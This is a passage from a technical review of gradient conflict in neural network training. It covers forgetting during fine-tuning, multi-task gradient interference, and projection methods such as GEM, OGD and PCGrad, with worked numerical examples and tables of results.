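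Replaying the passages with the highest predicted forgetting reduced the damage to other pre-training text more than replaying random passages did. Replaying passages chosen by gradient inner product did no better than replaying random ones.

### Accurate for small changes, wrong about forgetting

Su and Zhang (2026), in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, tested the first-order approach under favourable conditions, with plain gradient descent, short runs of 40 or 80 steps, and low-rank adapters that restrict how the weights can move. They used models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights and protected 64 facts in each run. Some were invented facts that the model had just learned, and the new task taught it more facts of the same form. Others were true facts it knew from pre-training, and the new task taught it false statements about other subjects.

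A fact's margin is the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of the most likely wrong answer. The margin was checked every ten steps, and a fact counted as forgotten if its margin was below zero at any check.

They built their first-order model by nudging the weights in one of eight directions, repeating the training run with the same batches, and recording how much each margin changed by the end. The eight directions came from the gradients of the protected facts. They then used the measured responses to predict the effects of new combinations of nudges. The predictions correlated with the measured changes at 0.974 to 0.998 across six models. An inner product of two gradients at the starting weights is a cruder predictor because it ignores the training that follows the nudge.

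Su and Zhang then made five predictions from the model and wrote down in advance what would count as success. All five failed on new data:

- Estimated probabilities of forgetting were off by 0.060 on average, above the limit of 0.05, and every error was a false alarm.
- Changing the direction of the random noise in training was supposed to change the forgetting rate by 0.145. The measured difference was 0.032.
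- A statistic meant to rank facts by how badly the model would mispredict them had a rank correlation of 0.639 in the first data and 0.075 on new facts.
- Two training histories that had left the facts with identical margins did not have the same future.
- A projection of the facts' gradients predicted how far runs from the same state would drift apart, but not in which direction.

Much of this is due to how far the weights move. In Qwen3 0.6B, Su and Zhang had checked the predictive model only for weight changes of up to 0.08, where its relative error was already 0.37. A typical fact had a margin of 0.71, which changed by about 0.50 per unit of weight movement, so the weights had to move about 1.4 before the language model forgot the fact, about 18 times the largest change they had checked. Random differences between batches alone moved the weights about 0.77 in 40 steps, so even a run in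 which the language model forgot nothing went outside the range they had checked.

### Which facts are safe

Because the model could not predict which facts would be forgotten, Su and Zhang looked for facts whose forgetting it could rule out. They ran the fine-tuning once as a reference and computed two numbers for each fact that was retained.

The first, a, is the fact's safety cushion, equal to its lowest margin during the reference run minus 0.01. The second, R, is the largest shift in the margin that could result from changes in the fact's response to a nudge over the run. If a fact's margin never fell below 0.81, then a is 0.80. With an R of 0.3, the shift can't exceed the cushion. With an R of 2 it could, and a model fitted to one run is unreliable for predicting what will happen to the fact in another.

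The fine-tuning was repeated with the batches in new orders, usually 32 times, for each of 112 combinations of model, data, learning rate and random seed. Of the facts that survived the reference run, 31% had R below a, and the models forgot them in 0 of 44,976 pairs of a fact and a run. A looser rule that ignored R classified 81% of the facts as safe, but it failed on 34 facts across 14 of the 112 combinations. All 34 had R of at least a.

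An R above a indicates that a model may forget a fact, but the models remembered most such facts in every run. The risk of forgetting grew with the ratio of R to a. Among facts with an R at least 16 times a, the models forgot 63% in at least one run.

Su and Zhang noticed the pattern only after looking at some of the data. They then tested it on 43 new conditions, where facts with R below a again survived. But the looser rule failed on only three facts in these conditions, so the claim about where failures occur still rests mostly on the earlier data. The method also requires a complete reference run and many replays. Measuring the responses took as much computation as 38 training runs (the median) for 40 steps and 68 for 80 steps. Repeating the training 59 times without losing a fact would support, with 95% confidence, the same conclusion that the risk of forgetting is below 5%.

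### Why the three results differ

| | Yang and colleagues | Jin and Ren | Su and Zhang |
|---|---|---|---|
| New material | Questions from the same dataset | 85 varied tasks | New facts, often of the same form |
| Old material | Mastered questions | Passages of pre-training text | 64 protected facts |
| Training | 25 passes, mainly plain gradient descent | 1,000 steps | 40 or 80 steps, plain gradient descent |
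| Test of prediction | Most against least negative third | Correlation over all pairs | Forecasts for separate facts and runs |
| Outcome | 48.9% against 1.4% (Qwen 1.5B, MMLU) | 0.061 and −0.003 | Five failed forecasts |

The indicator worked far better in Yang and colleagues' experiment than in Jin and Ren's. Comparing only the outer thirds always makes a relationship look stronger than a correlation over the whole range does, but this effect is too small to explain the gap. Suppose the inner product and a question's susceptibility to forgetting are both normally distributed, and the model forgets 21.4% of questions overall, as Qwen 1.5B did on MMLU. A correlation of 0.061 would then produce forgetting rates of about 23% and 20% in the outer thirds, while rates of 48.9% and 1.4% require a correlation of about 0.7.

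The kind of data probably accounts for a large part of the difference. Yang and colleagues compared questions with the same format, all answered with a single letter or number. A change that pushes the model towards one answer on a new question easily does the same on the old ones, so the tangent kernel is likely to be large and the model's errors determine which old questions it gets worse at. A Reddit passage and a news summarisation task have much less in common, so their gradients are likely to be nearly perpendicular, where small measurement errors can outweigh the signal. Much of the variation in forgetting also came from how fragile the passages themselves were. Sharing a format doesn't guarantee good predictions, though, as the results for Llama 3B on MedQA show.

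The second difference is how far the weights moved. Yang and colleagues' ranking comes from their runs with plain gradient descent, in which Qwen 1.5B learned only a quarter of the new MMLU answers. With Adam, it learned 95%. Su and Zhang's runs were much shorter than Jin and Ren's but still went well beyond the range in which a first-order model was accurate. The freezing method's success over 25 passes does not contradict this. Its rule uses the gradients at the current weights, so it only has to be accurate for the next step, not for the whole run as a forecast from the starting weights does.

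How quickly a forecast goes out of date depends on the optimizer. Under plain gradient descent, Su and Zhang found that doubling a nudge roughly doubled its effect on the margins throughout the run. Under Adam, this proportionality broke down after about ten steps. Jin and Ren trained for 1,000 steps with a software library whose default optimizer is AdamW, a close relative of Adam. If they kept the default, their run was easily long enough for a similar breakdown to make an estimate based on starting gradients inaccurate.

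No study varied these conditions one at a time, so their relative importance is a matter of judgement. Computing the correlation from Jin and Ren's table separately for tasks and passages that resemble each other could help settle the question.

### Tokens that the new data rarely uses

Gradient similarity barely detects another source of forgetting. A language model stores a vector, called an output embedding, for every token it can produce. It scores each candidate for the next token by taking the inner product of that token's output embedding with the model's final activations. Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, found that much of the forgetting comes from changes to the output embeddings of tokens that rarely appear in the new training text.

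Suppose a model trained mostly on English continues training on Korean text. At every position, the loss falls if the model raises the score of the correct Korean token and lowers all the others. The score of an English token that never appears therefore gets a tiny downward push each time, and the token's embedding is pushed in much the same direction. With plain gradient descent, these pushes would stay tiny, but under Adam's scaling a consistent slope of 0.0000001 produces about as large a step as a slope of 0.00001. The embeddings of absent tokens therefore drift almost as fast as weights with slopes a hundred times larger.

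To find where forgetting arises, Han and colleagues froze one group of weights at a time while training models on 40 million tokens of Korean. In five models with up to 1.4 billion weights, freezing the output-embedding weights with the smallest gradients reduced forgetting by 31% to 51% without lowering how much the models learned. Freezing an equal number of weights outside the embeddings reduced forgetting by 0.4% to 12.3%.

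The proposed remedy is to raise the small constant in Adam's denominator from the usual 0.00000001 to 0.0001, for the output embeddings only. Weights with tiny gradients then take tiny steps. This removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting in seven settings, with models of up to 12 billion weights, and mostly left new learning intact. In one model, however, the change had little benefit and reduced the learning of Korean for two of six random seeds. Repairing the drifted embeddings after training recovered less than 5% of what was lost.

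How much a model forgets this way depends on the vocabulary of the new data. Han and colleagues measured the share of next tokens in the old text that occur fewer than 1,000 times in the new text. For the Pythia models, the share was 33.9% when the new text was mathematics, 55.9% for computer code and 63.2% for Korean. Pythia 410M's loss on the old text rose by 0.043, 0.080 and 0.657, respectively. Calculating the share requires no training or gradients, and it correctly ranked the three domains by forgetting in all three models they tried. It did not predict the amount of forgetting well across different models (rank correlation 0.60).

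Han and colleagues did not measure the cosine between old and new gradients, but judging from their figures, a cosine over the whole network would miss most of this drift. In Pythia 410M, the low-gradient group contains 38.7 million output-embedding weights with typical slopes below 0.000001, while about 271 million weights in the body have typical slopes of at least 0.00001. The low-gradient group therefore makes up at most about 0.15% of the squared length of the new data's gradient. Even if the old data's gradient lay entirely in those weights, they could change the cosine by at most about 0.04. Yet freezing them removed 31% of the forgetting.

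Comparing the old gradient with Adam's update would give these output embeddings their proper influence, because the update moves them at nearly full speed. The comparison could still detect interference too late, because on text the model has already learned well, the average old gradient for these embeddings is close to zero until they have drifted. Measuring the cosine separately for the output embeddings, and repeatedly during training, would be more useful than a single value for the whole network.

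This limitation matters less when the new data uses familiar vocabulary. When Han and colleagues fine-tuned two Pythia models on Alpaca, a set of English instructions, freezing all the output embeddings reduced forgetting by less than 3%. Freezing the layers that process each token separately reduced it by 28% in one model and 40% in the other, but the models also learned less.

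## Gradient conflict and final performance when tasks are trained together

In joint training, every step follows all the tasks' gradients at once, so a negative cosine between two tasks' gradients often slows progress on both without making either worse. Developers mostly care about how well the network does each task on new data when training ends. Gradient conflict during training is a poor guide to this, though it is a fair guide to how easily the network fits its training data.

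### One task against the whole group

In *Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?*, Mueller, Dredze and Andrews (2024) tested how gradient conflict relates to final performance. They split CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, into 20 tasks of five classes each, such as telling kinds of fish apart. Each task had about 2,500 training images. They trained each of three target tasks with randomly chosen partners, in groups of 2, 5, 10 and 20 tasks. In every epoch they computed the cosine between the target task's gradient and the whole group's combined gradient, averaged over 200 batches.

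When this cosine was lower, the loss was sharper around the final weights, meaning a small change in the weights raised the loss more. Gradients also varied more between examples, and they were larger early in training. Earlier research had linked all three to worse performance on new data. But the cosine had almost no correlation with the target task's test accuracy. The fish task reached its highest accuracy with the partners whose combined gradient was least aligned with its own.

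The combined gradient includes the target task's own gradient, so the cosine between the two falls as the group grows, even if no tasks conflict. If all the gradients had the same length and were at right angles, the cosine would be 0.71 for two tasks, 0.45 for five and 0.22 for twenty. Some of the apparent conflict may therefore come from group size, and the fish task may have done best because it trained alongside more images. The effect of group size could obscure a real link between conflict and accuracy, although the same cosine did show the link with sharpness.

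Mueller and colleagues also compared joint with separate training on clothing photographs, face attributes, street scenes and eight language tasks. On CIFAR-100, joint training with all 20 tasks changed the accuracy of seven tasks by a clear margin:

| Task | Change in test accuracy (points) | Change in sharpness |
|---|---|---|
| Fruits and vegetables | −8.81 | +0.17 |
| Outdoor scenes | −5.11 | +0.13 |
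| Large carnivores | −3.39 | +0.04 |
| Medium mammals | −2.89 | +0.05 |
| Fish | +3.49 | +0.05 |
| Invertebrates | +3.53 | +0.07 |
| Large herbivores | +3.92 | +0.05 |

The loss became sharper for all seven tasks, whether accuracy rose or fell, so the researchers concluded that sharpness can't explain which tasks benefit. This is a strict test because it requires the direction of the change in sharpness to correspond to the direction of the change in accuracy for every task. The two tasks that lost the most accuracy also sharpened the most, and the correlation across the seven is −0.72. Sharpness may still help to rank tasks, though seven tasks selected for their large changes are weak evidence.

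### Why fitting and generalising come apart

A training gradient gives a direction for changing a network's weights to better fit the training data. A large network can usually fit the same data with many different weight settings, which can give different answers on new examples. Training on a second task influences which of these settings the network reaches.

Mueller and colleagues trained a network on 25,000 photographs of clothing, then added a second task with 25,000 more. Test accuracy on the first task rose when the new photographs had correct labels and fell when the labels were shuffled. This difference in accuracy was already present when the networks were compared at equal training loss, while that loss was still more than 1,000 times its final value. If conflict had hurt the first task only by stopping the network from fitting it properly, the difference should have appeared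 near the end of training.

A model with two weights is enough to show that a second task can conflict with the main task throughout training and still help it. Let the output be w1x1 + w2x2 and the loss half the squared error. The main task has one training example, with input (1, 1) and target 1. Its test example has input (1, −1) and the same target, so the true rule uses only x1. Training on the main task alone from zero weights ends at weights (0.5, 0.5), which fit the training example exactly but give an output of 0 on the test example.

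A second task, trained jointly with the first, has one example, with input (0, 1) and correct answer 0. With small steps, the cosine between the two tasks' gradients is −0.71 at every step after the first. Joint training ends at (1, 0), which also gives the correct answer on the test example. It takes much longer, because the main task's training error eventually shrinks at about a fifth of the speed it would alone. Here the negative cosine correctly predicts slow fitting, but the disagreement it reflects also rules out the wrong solution.

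Real networks behave similarly. In *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale*, joint models that did better than separate ones on test data had generally fitted their training data worse. The paper compares this with data augmentation, which alters training images to make them harder to fit and often improves accuracy on new images.

### Counting conflicting pairs

The same study tracked the share of task pairs whose gradients had a negative cosine in each epoch. The data included 40 facial attributes, several indoor-scene tasks such as depth estimation, and DomainNet, which has images of the same 345 classes in six styles, including photographs, paintings and sketches.

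A very high share of gradient conflicts usually coincided with poor model performance, mostly early in training. Below that level, the share did not correlate well with performance. It often rose towards the end of a run, even though the loss kept falling and the final model performed no worse. This rise is not surprising, since the task gradients have to cancel at the minimum of the summed loss.

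The share of conflicts and performance largely depended on different factors. The variance in the share of conflicts was about 28 times as large between learning rates as between network widths on the indoor scenes, and nearly 6 times as large on DomainNet. Performance depended heavily on network size. For photographs paired with sketches, joint training did worse than separate training in small networks and better in large ones. The task weights in the summed loss also had little effect on the share of conflicts, but tuning them for a small network on DomainNet raised average accuracy from 46.8% to 48.0%.

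DomainNet's quick hand drawings are one case that supports the indicator. At every network size, they stood out from the other five styles both in how often their gradients conflicted and in how joint training affected performance. This fits Zhang and Cheng's suggestion to treat negative cosines as information about how tasks are related, rather than as a fault to repair. However, ranking the ordinary pairs is harder than spotting such a clear outlier.

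### Angles and lengths

If gradient conflict between tasks explained why joint training goes wrong, gradients should conflict more between tasks than between examples of a single task. *Examining Common Paradigms in Multi-Task Learning* compares the gradients of two tasks on one image with the gradients of one task on two images. On street scenes, with object labelling and depth estimation as the tasks, the cosine similarities between tasks fell entirely within the range of those between images. On face attributes, the similarities between images mostly fell within the range of those between tasks. The paper describes the comparison as indirect, but the results give no reason to think that conflicting gradient directions are a problem specific to multi-task training.

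The researchers compared the lengths of two gradients, a and b, using the score 2ab/(a² + b²), which is 1 when the lengths are equal and about 0.2 when one gradient is ten times as long as the other. The average score was lower between tasks than between images for every dataset and network they tried, meaning that gradient lengths were less similar between tasks.

Whether conflicting gradients do harm also depends on their lengths. A small joint step can raise one task's loss only if the other task's gradient is longer, and counting negative cosines ignores length.

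In *Multi-Task Learning for Metal Alloy Property Prediction* (2025), data imbalance seems to have mattered more than gradient direction. A network learned to predict the hardness and electrical resistivity of alloys, and the cosines between the task gradients stayed near zero or slightly below. Hardness predictions explained 87% of the variance when the network also trained on 5,000 resistivity samples, but only 67% when it trained on all 52,388, about 65 for every hardness sample. The paper treats the near-zero cosines as confirmation that the gradients conflict, but they are at least as consistent with data imbalance.

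The choice of optimizer can matter more than either. The comparison of tasks and images also included networks trained on two sets of scenes with Adam and with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum, using the summed loss and several specialised multi-task methods. A run was Pareto-optimal if no other run matched it on every measure and beat it on at least one. On the street scenes, all 15 Pareto-optimal runs used Adam. On the indoor scenes, 27 used Adam and 7 used SGD. The plain summed loss with Adam was Pareto-optimal in three of the four combinations of dataset and network.

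Part of the reason may be how Adam handles scale. Measuring depth in centimetres instead of metres could make the depth loss 100 times as large. Adam divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. In layers used only for depth, both grow a hundredfold, so the step stays the same, whereas an SGD step would be 100 times as large. The scale doesn't cancel in the shared weights, where Adam's averages combine all the tasks, so this is at best a partial explanation.

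### Choosing which tasks to train together

If some tasks help each other and others don't, a developer can split them between several networks. Fifty, Amid and colleagues (2021), in *Efficiently Identifying Task Groupings for Multi-Task Learning*, choose the groups with a trial step. They train all the tasks in one network and regularly compute

affinity of task i onto task j = 1 − (j's loss after a step on i) / (j's loss before it)

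The step changes only the shared weights, and both losses come from the same batch. A positive affinity means the step on i lowered j's loss. In the earlier two-weight example, a step of 0.1 on B raised A's loss from 0.5 to 0.53, so B's affinity onto A is −0.06. A step of the same size on A lowered B's loss from 1 to 0.9, so A's affinity onto B is 0.1. The cosine similarity is 0.89 in both directions.

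For a short step, the affinity is approximately the step size η times the inner product of the two tasks' gradients, divided by task j's loss. It can therefore favour a task with a long gradient over one with a higher cosine, as the inner product can. It also includes the effect of curvature.

Fifty and colleagues average the affinities over the training run. For a group of three or more, they estimate the benefit to one task as the average affinity of the other tasks onto it, which ignores any effect that appears only when several tasks combine. They search for the set of groups with the highest total estimated benefit. On a large set of indoor scenes, the resulting networks had a test loss 10.0% lower than one network trained on all the tasks. Choosing the groups was 11.6 times faster than with an established method that trains many networks and compares them. Every network had the same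 number of weights, so splitting the tasks increased the total number of weights, which may explain some of the gain.

As Fifty and colleagues acknowledge, a high affinity at one step does not guarantee good performance at the end of training. Suppose a model has one weight, θ, which starts at 0, and the main loss is (θ − 1)². Partner B has the loss (θ − 10)² and partner C has (θ − 1.5)². At the start, both partners' gradients have a cosine similarity of 1 with the main task's gradient. With a step size of 0.01, B's affinity onto the main task is 0.36 and C's is 0.06, so B looks six times as useful. But training with B ends at θ = 5.5, where the main loss is 20.25, while training with C ends at θ = 1.25, where it is 0.0625. Averaging affinity over a long run corrects the mistake, because B's affinity turns negative once θ has passed 1.

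Fifty and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, training with the higher-affinity partner improves the main task more on the next joint step. The conditions, which they call mild, look demanding. If the gradients have equal lengths and the step is as long as the proof allows, the result covers every pair of partners only if the main loss's strongest curvature is at most 1.125 times its weakest. If it is twice the weakest, the result applies only when the rejected partner's gradient has a cosine below −0.75 with the main task's gradient. Curvature in deep networks varies far more than that, so the support for using affinity comes from the experiments.

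### Conflict in large language models

Most of this evidence comes from networks that are small by current standards. *PiKE* reports that conflict between tasks becomes rare in larger language models. The researchers trained a model with 1 billion weights on web text in six languages and one with 750 million weights on English text from six kinds of source, such as books, news and forums. Throughout training, they measured the cosine between the gradients of each pair of languages or sources. The cosines started high and fell. Cosines between languages seldom went below −0.1 and were higher for related languages such as English and German, while cosines between the English sources stayed mostly positive.

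The method they built on this finding uses no angles at all. Every 1,000 steps, it updates each task's share w of the training batch:

new w = w × exp(ζ1 × ‖gradient‖² − ζ2 × noise / 2b)

Here b is the batch size, the noise is the variance of the task's gradient, and ζ1 and ζ2 are constants that the developer tunes. The method then rescales the shares to add up to 1. Tasks with large, consistent gradients get more data. The supporting theory requires conflict to be weak. For six tasks with equal shares, this condition holds if every cosine between task gradients stays above −0.2, as the measured cosines did. In a model trained on English and Hindi, the method reached 30.0% average accuracy on a sentence-completion test, compared with 28.0% for the best fixed shares and 25% for guessing.

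Low conflict did not mean that each language did as well as it would have alone. The researchers also trained models of the same size for the same number of steps on a single language. These are the perplexities on new text, a measure derived from the loss, where lower is better:

| Training text | English | Hindi | German |
|---|---|---|---|
| One language only | 9.30 | 3.87 | 7.72 |
| English and Hindi, equal shares | 10.60 | 4.22 | – |
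| All three, equal shares | 11.13 | 4.45 | 9.29 |

Performance in every language got worse as others were added, probably because each language received a smaller share of a fixed training budget, which the cosine between gradients doesn't measure. The adaptive method also improved some languages while making others worse. With three languages, English improved from 11.13 to 9.49, but German worsened from 9.29 to 13.87. Mixing did help the model trained on English text, where equal shares of all six sources gave an average accuracy of 46.4% on four question sets, compared with 43.6% for the best single source.

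In most measurements from 2026, the gradients of different tasks are close to perpendicular in larger models. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) inserted examples of a rare task into ordinary text and measured the cosine similarity between the ordinary text's gradient and the task's gradient on the neurons that carried out the task. The average was 0.10 in a model with 20 million weights and below 0.0001 in one with 1 billion. The larger models also retained the rare task better.

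Two other measurements look like evidence against *PiKE* but show only an absence of agreement between gradients. *Decouple before Integration* (2026) reports a conflict ratio close to 0.5 between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning throughout joint training of a language model. In *The Double Dilemma in Multi-Task Radiology Report Generation* (2026), the gradient for writing a report on a scan had a negative cosine with the gradients of auxiliary clinical tasks 53.8% of the time. The radiology paper treats this as proof of an intrinsic conflict, but unrelated gradients would also conflict about 50% of the time.

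*SPICE* (2026) reports that gradients from individual examples often conflict when developers select training data for language models. Conflict between tasks can still be rare, because averaging the gradients over a task's examples cancels much of the disagreement among them.

The size of the overlap still doesn't determine final performance after joint training. *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* compares the total weight changes from separately training a model with 1.5 billion weights on maths, science, logic and code, rather than gradients at a single step. With supervised fine-tuning, the changes had absolute cosine similarities from 0.1 to nearly 1, and some pairs, such as maths and code, pointed in opposite directions. With reinforcement learning, the cosine similarities averaged about 0.00001.

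| Training | Tasks in sequence | Tasks mixed together |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | −23.1% | +7.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | +24.9% | +12.6% |

The figures are average changes in accuracy relative to the original model. When tasks with overlapping updates were trained in sequence, accuracy fell severely. Training the same tasks together improved accuracy on all four, but only slightly for maths and code. With reinforcement learning, updates were nearly perpendicular, yet accuracy rose twice as much when the tasks were trained in sequence as when they were mixed.

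Image models can also tolerate some conflict. *MTV* (2026) trained one image network on four objectives at once, including matching images to text and estimating depth. The average cosines between pairs of objectives' gradients ranged from 0.14 to 0.27, and 16% to 24% of batches had negative cosines. Joint training still scored higher than adding the objectives one by one with the same amount of data, by 3.5 points on image classification and 4.6 points on labelling the parts of a scene.

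### What conflict does predict

Gradient conflict is more informative about how well a network fits its training data. Mueller and colleagues found that joint training generally ended at a higher training loss than separate training, which they attribute to conflict between the tasks. *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026) tracks the connection over time in language models trained to process series of measurements. In models already trained on text, the gradients of different examples were aligned from the first step, and the loss fell immediately. In models with random starting weights, alignment stayed near zero until some point between steps 64 and 256, and the loss began to fall only then. The paper cites Mircea and colleagues, who in 2025 attributed slow progress in language models to "zero-sum learning", in which lowering the loss on some examples raises it on others.

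The connection between gradient conflict and performance is partly arithmetic, because when the gradients of different examples cancel, their average is small and a step along it reduces the loss only slightly, to first order. The connection is still useful to a developer who wants to know why a loss has stopped falling.

Whether slow fitting affects the final result depends on the amount of data. Mueller and colleagues looked for a correlation between gradient conflict and test accuracy in three target tasks with about 2,500 images each. A network can easily memorise so few images, so extra tasks may help by preventing that, even if they slow training. The billion-weight models in *PiKE* trained on about 31 billion tokens, while the English part of their source text contains 2,733 billion. Such a model rarely sees the same passage twice, so its training loss is close to its loss on new text.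 Anything that slows fitting therefore also worsens its performance on new text after a given amount of training.

The very weak correlation between gradient conflict and test accuracy in small image tasks may therefore not hold when training large language models. *PiKE* measured conflict in that setting and found little, but did not test whether the language pairs with the lowest gradient cosine similarity also lost the most performance from sharing a model.

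## What happens when the conflict is removed

If negative inner products between gradients cause interference, a training method that removes them should prevent it. This is a stronger test than a correlation, because a third factor, such as large weight changes, could produce both the conflict and the damage. In sequential training, methods that remove the conflict prevent much of the forgetting. In joint training, a well-tuned weighted sum of the losses usually works as well as these methods. Neither result establishes whether the conflict causes interference, because the methods also change the length of each step, the weight each task receives and the noise in the updates.

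### Constraining each step on a new task

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato built Gradient Episodic Memory (GEM), which stores some examples of every old task. Each training step on the new task goes like this:

1. Compute the gradient on the new examples.
2. Compute one gradient for each old task from its stored examples, at the current weights.
3. If the new gradient has no negative inner product with any old gradient, use it unchanged.
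4. Otherwise, use the closest vector that has no negative inner product with any old gradient.

Finding the closest vector means minimising a squared distance under linear constraints, which is a quadratic program. An equivalent form has one unknown per old task instead of one per weight, so the twentieth task needs only 19 unknowns. The constraints forbid only negative dot products with the old tasks' gradients, so old losses may still fall.

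With a single old task A and a new task B, the solution for conflicting gradients is a formula:

update = gB − (gA · gB / ‖gA‖²) × gA

For gA = (3, 4) and gB = (3, −4), the inner product is −7 and ‖gA‖² is 25, so removing the conflicting component from gB gives the update (3, −4) + 0.28 × (3, 4) = (3.84, −2.88). Its inner product with gA is 0, and its inner product with gB is 23.04, compared with 25 for gB itself. To first order, the step leaves A's loss unchanged and reduces B's loss by about 8% less than a step using gB at the same learning rate.

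When the two gradients conflict, the formula adds a positive multiple of A's gradient, so the update above is the same one joint training would make with a weight of 0.28 on task A. GEM is therefore a form of replay that uses just enough of the old gradient to cancel the first-order harm. If a network trained this way forgets less, part of the reason may be that it is still being trained on the old tasks.

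On the twenty rotated-digit tasks, plain sequential training ended at an average accuracy of 0.43, while GEM reached 0.89, the same as training on shuffled data. Accuracy on a task fell by an average of 0.02 after the network moved on, compared with 0.40 for plain training. On small images split into 20 tasks, GEM's final accuracy rose from 0.487 with 200 stored examples to 0.654 with 5,120. More stored examples give better estimates of the old gradients, but they also give more varied practice. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato also added a small constant that pushed updates further towards the old gradients than the constraint required, so GEM did slightly more than remove conflict.

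*Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM* (Chaudhry, Ranzato and colleagues, 2018) replaced GEM's separate constraints with a single one. A-GEM draws a random batch from all the stored examples, computes its average gradient, and applies the formula above if the new gradient conflicts with it. Training was about 100 times faster than with GEM, and average accuracy was similar. GEM was better at limiting the worst forgetting on any single task, as one would expect, because a new gradient can agree with the average and still conflict with the gradient for one task.

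As tasks accumulated, GEM had to correct the update at almost every step, while A-GEM did so much less often. Corrections can be frequent even when tasks aren't strongly opposed. If the new gradient were unrelated to those of ten old tasks, each inner product would be negative half the time, and at least one would be negative 99.9% of the time.

A-GEM still performed substantially worse than joint training on the same examples, so removing the first-order conflict with the average stored gradient did not fully solve the problem. The constraint does not account for curvature and protects only what the stored examples represent.

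### Protecting outputs instead of losses

Farajtabar, Azizan and colleagues (2019), in *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning*, protected the network's outputs, because the loss gradient of a well-learned example is close to zero. After each task, their method (OGD) computes the gradient of the network's score for the correct class on each example in a sample. It then makes these gradient vectors orthogonal to one another and stores them. During later tasks, it subtracts from each new gradient its component along every stored vector.

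OGD removes both positive and negative components of the new gradient, so to first order it blocks helpful as well as harmful changes to the old scores. The remaining gradient still lowers the new task's loss if the step is short enough.

In one test, a network learned five digit-recognition tasks, each with the pixels shuffled in a different way. These are its accuracies, in percent, after the last task:

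| Method | Task 1 | Task 5 | Average of all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential training | 60.6 | 92.4 | 79.6 |
| OGD | 79.5 | 92.4 | 88.4 |
| A-GEM | 85.5 | 93.9 | 89.4 |
| Joint training | 93.2 | 88.4 | 91.1 |

OGD closed about three quarters of the gap between sequential and joint training, and A-GEM closed slightly more. OGD probably helps more by keeping updates out of directions that would sharply raise the old task's loss than by removing conflict between loss gradients, since the loss gradient of a fully learned task is zero.

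In orthogonal gradient descent (OGD), the stored gradients go out of date as the weights change. Farajtabar and colleagues found that large learning rates made OGD worse, and attributed this to steps that left the region where the stored gradients were accurate. In *Generalisation Guarantees for Continual Learning with Orthogonal Gradient Descent*, Bennani, Doan and Sugiyama (2020) proved that OGD resists forgetting if the tangent kernel stays fixed, but found that changes in the kernel matter in practice.

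*Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* (2025) describes a more selective method, which compares the new gradient with a random sample of stored gradients and takes the highest cosine similarity. The method accepts the update if this similarity is high, projects it as OGD does if it is moderate, and discards it if it is low. In the experiments, the threshold for accepting an update was between 0.80 and 0.95.

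The highest cosine is a poor test for conflict. Suppose the stored gradients are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the new gradient is (5, −1). The cosines are 0.98 and −0.20, so the method accepts the update even though it conflicts with the second stored gradient.

Selective projection gave mixed results. Average accuracy on a sequence of three tasks with shuffled pixels was 79.4% with selective projection, 80.1% with OGD and 80.3% with plain training. On a sequence of five tasks that each used different digits, the averages were 80.5%, 68.0% and 75.7%, respectively. Selective projection's clear advantage was memory use, which fell from 1,442 to 154 megabytes on the five digit tasks. A method that compares no gradients and instead penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks averaged 94.3% and 97.0% on the two sequences, so preventing forgetting evidently does not require measuring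 gradient angles.

In sequential experiments, plain training is a weak baseline because it gives the old tasks no weight, so almost any method that takes them into account will beat it. Replay is a more informative comparison, and Yang and colleagues' method of freezing conflicting weights in language models prevented more forgetting than replay did.

### Projecting task gradients in joint training

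PCGrad, the method that Yu and colleagues proposed for joint training, applies the same projection in both directions. If the gradients of two tasks conflict, each gradient loses its component along the other:

g1′ = g1 − (g1 · g2 / ‖g2‖²) × g2

g2′ = g2 − (g1 · g2 / ‖g1‖²) × g1

The optimizer then steps along the sum g1′ + g2′. With more than two tasks, the method projects each gradient against the others in random order.

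Let g1 = (1, 0) and g2 = (−3, 4). Their inner product is −3 and their cosine is −0.6. The plain sum is (−2, 4), whose inner product with g1 is −2, so a short step raises task 1's loss. The projections are

g1′ = (1, 0) + 0.12 × (−3, 4) = (0.64, 0.48)

g2′ = (−3, 4) + 3 × (1, 0) = (0, 4)

and their sum is (0.64, 4.48). Its inner product with g1 is 0.64, so a short step now lowers task 1's loss. Task 2 pays for this, because the inner product with its gradient falls from 22 to 16.

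The projected sum also equals 4 × g1 + 1.12 × g2, so PCGrad has the same effect on this step as multiplying task 1's loss by 4 and task 2's by 1.12. Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, proved that PCGrad always amounts to reweighting the losses, with weights that change at every step. With more than two tasks, the random order of the projections makes the weights partly random.

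When two conflicting gradients have equal length, PCGrad multiplies their sum by 1 minus their cosine similarity. For example, the gradients (3, 4) and (3, −4) add up to (6, 0) without projection and (7.68, 0) with it. The step is 28% longer in the same direction, which is equivalent to raising the learning rate for that step. If the lengthening were constant across steps, Adam's scaling would mostly cancel it.

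Yu and colleagues expected PCGrad to help when conflict coincides with very unequal gradient lengths and strong upward curvature. The longer gradient then dominates the sum, and because of the curvature, the update improves that gradient's task less and harms the other task more than expected from the slopes alone.

They proved that one PCGrad step does at least as well as one ordinary step on the summed loss when three requirements hold:

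- The cosine is at most −2ab/(a² + b²), where a and b are the lengths of the gradients.
- The curvature along the summed gradient is at least ξ times the highest curvature in any direction, where ξ = (1 − cosine²) × ‖g1 − g2‖² / ‖g1 + g2‖².
- The step size is at least 2 divided by the difference between these two quantities.

The requirement on the step size implies a step of at least 2 divided by the curvature along the summed gradient. An ordinary step that long no longer lowers the summed loss, so the proof applies only where ordinary training is already failing. It also doesn't cover the worked example. The cosine of −0.6 meets the requirement of being below −0.38, but with ξ at 1.02, the curvature along the summed gradient would have to exceed the highest curvature in any direction, which is impossible.

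PCGrad can also stop before it minimizes the summed loss. The one-weight losses from Du and colleagues, (θ − 10)² and θ², have slopes of opposite sign everywhere between 0 and 10. Each projection then removes the whole gradient, so the weight doesn't move. A weight at θ = 1 stays there with a summed loss of 82, although the minimum is 50, at θ = 5. Yu and colleagues argue that exactly opposite gradients are unlikely in real training because mini-batches are noisy.

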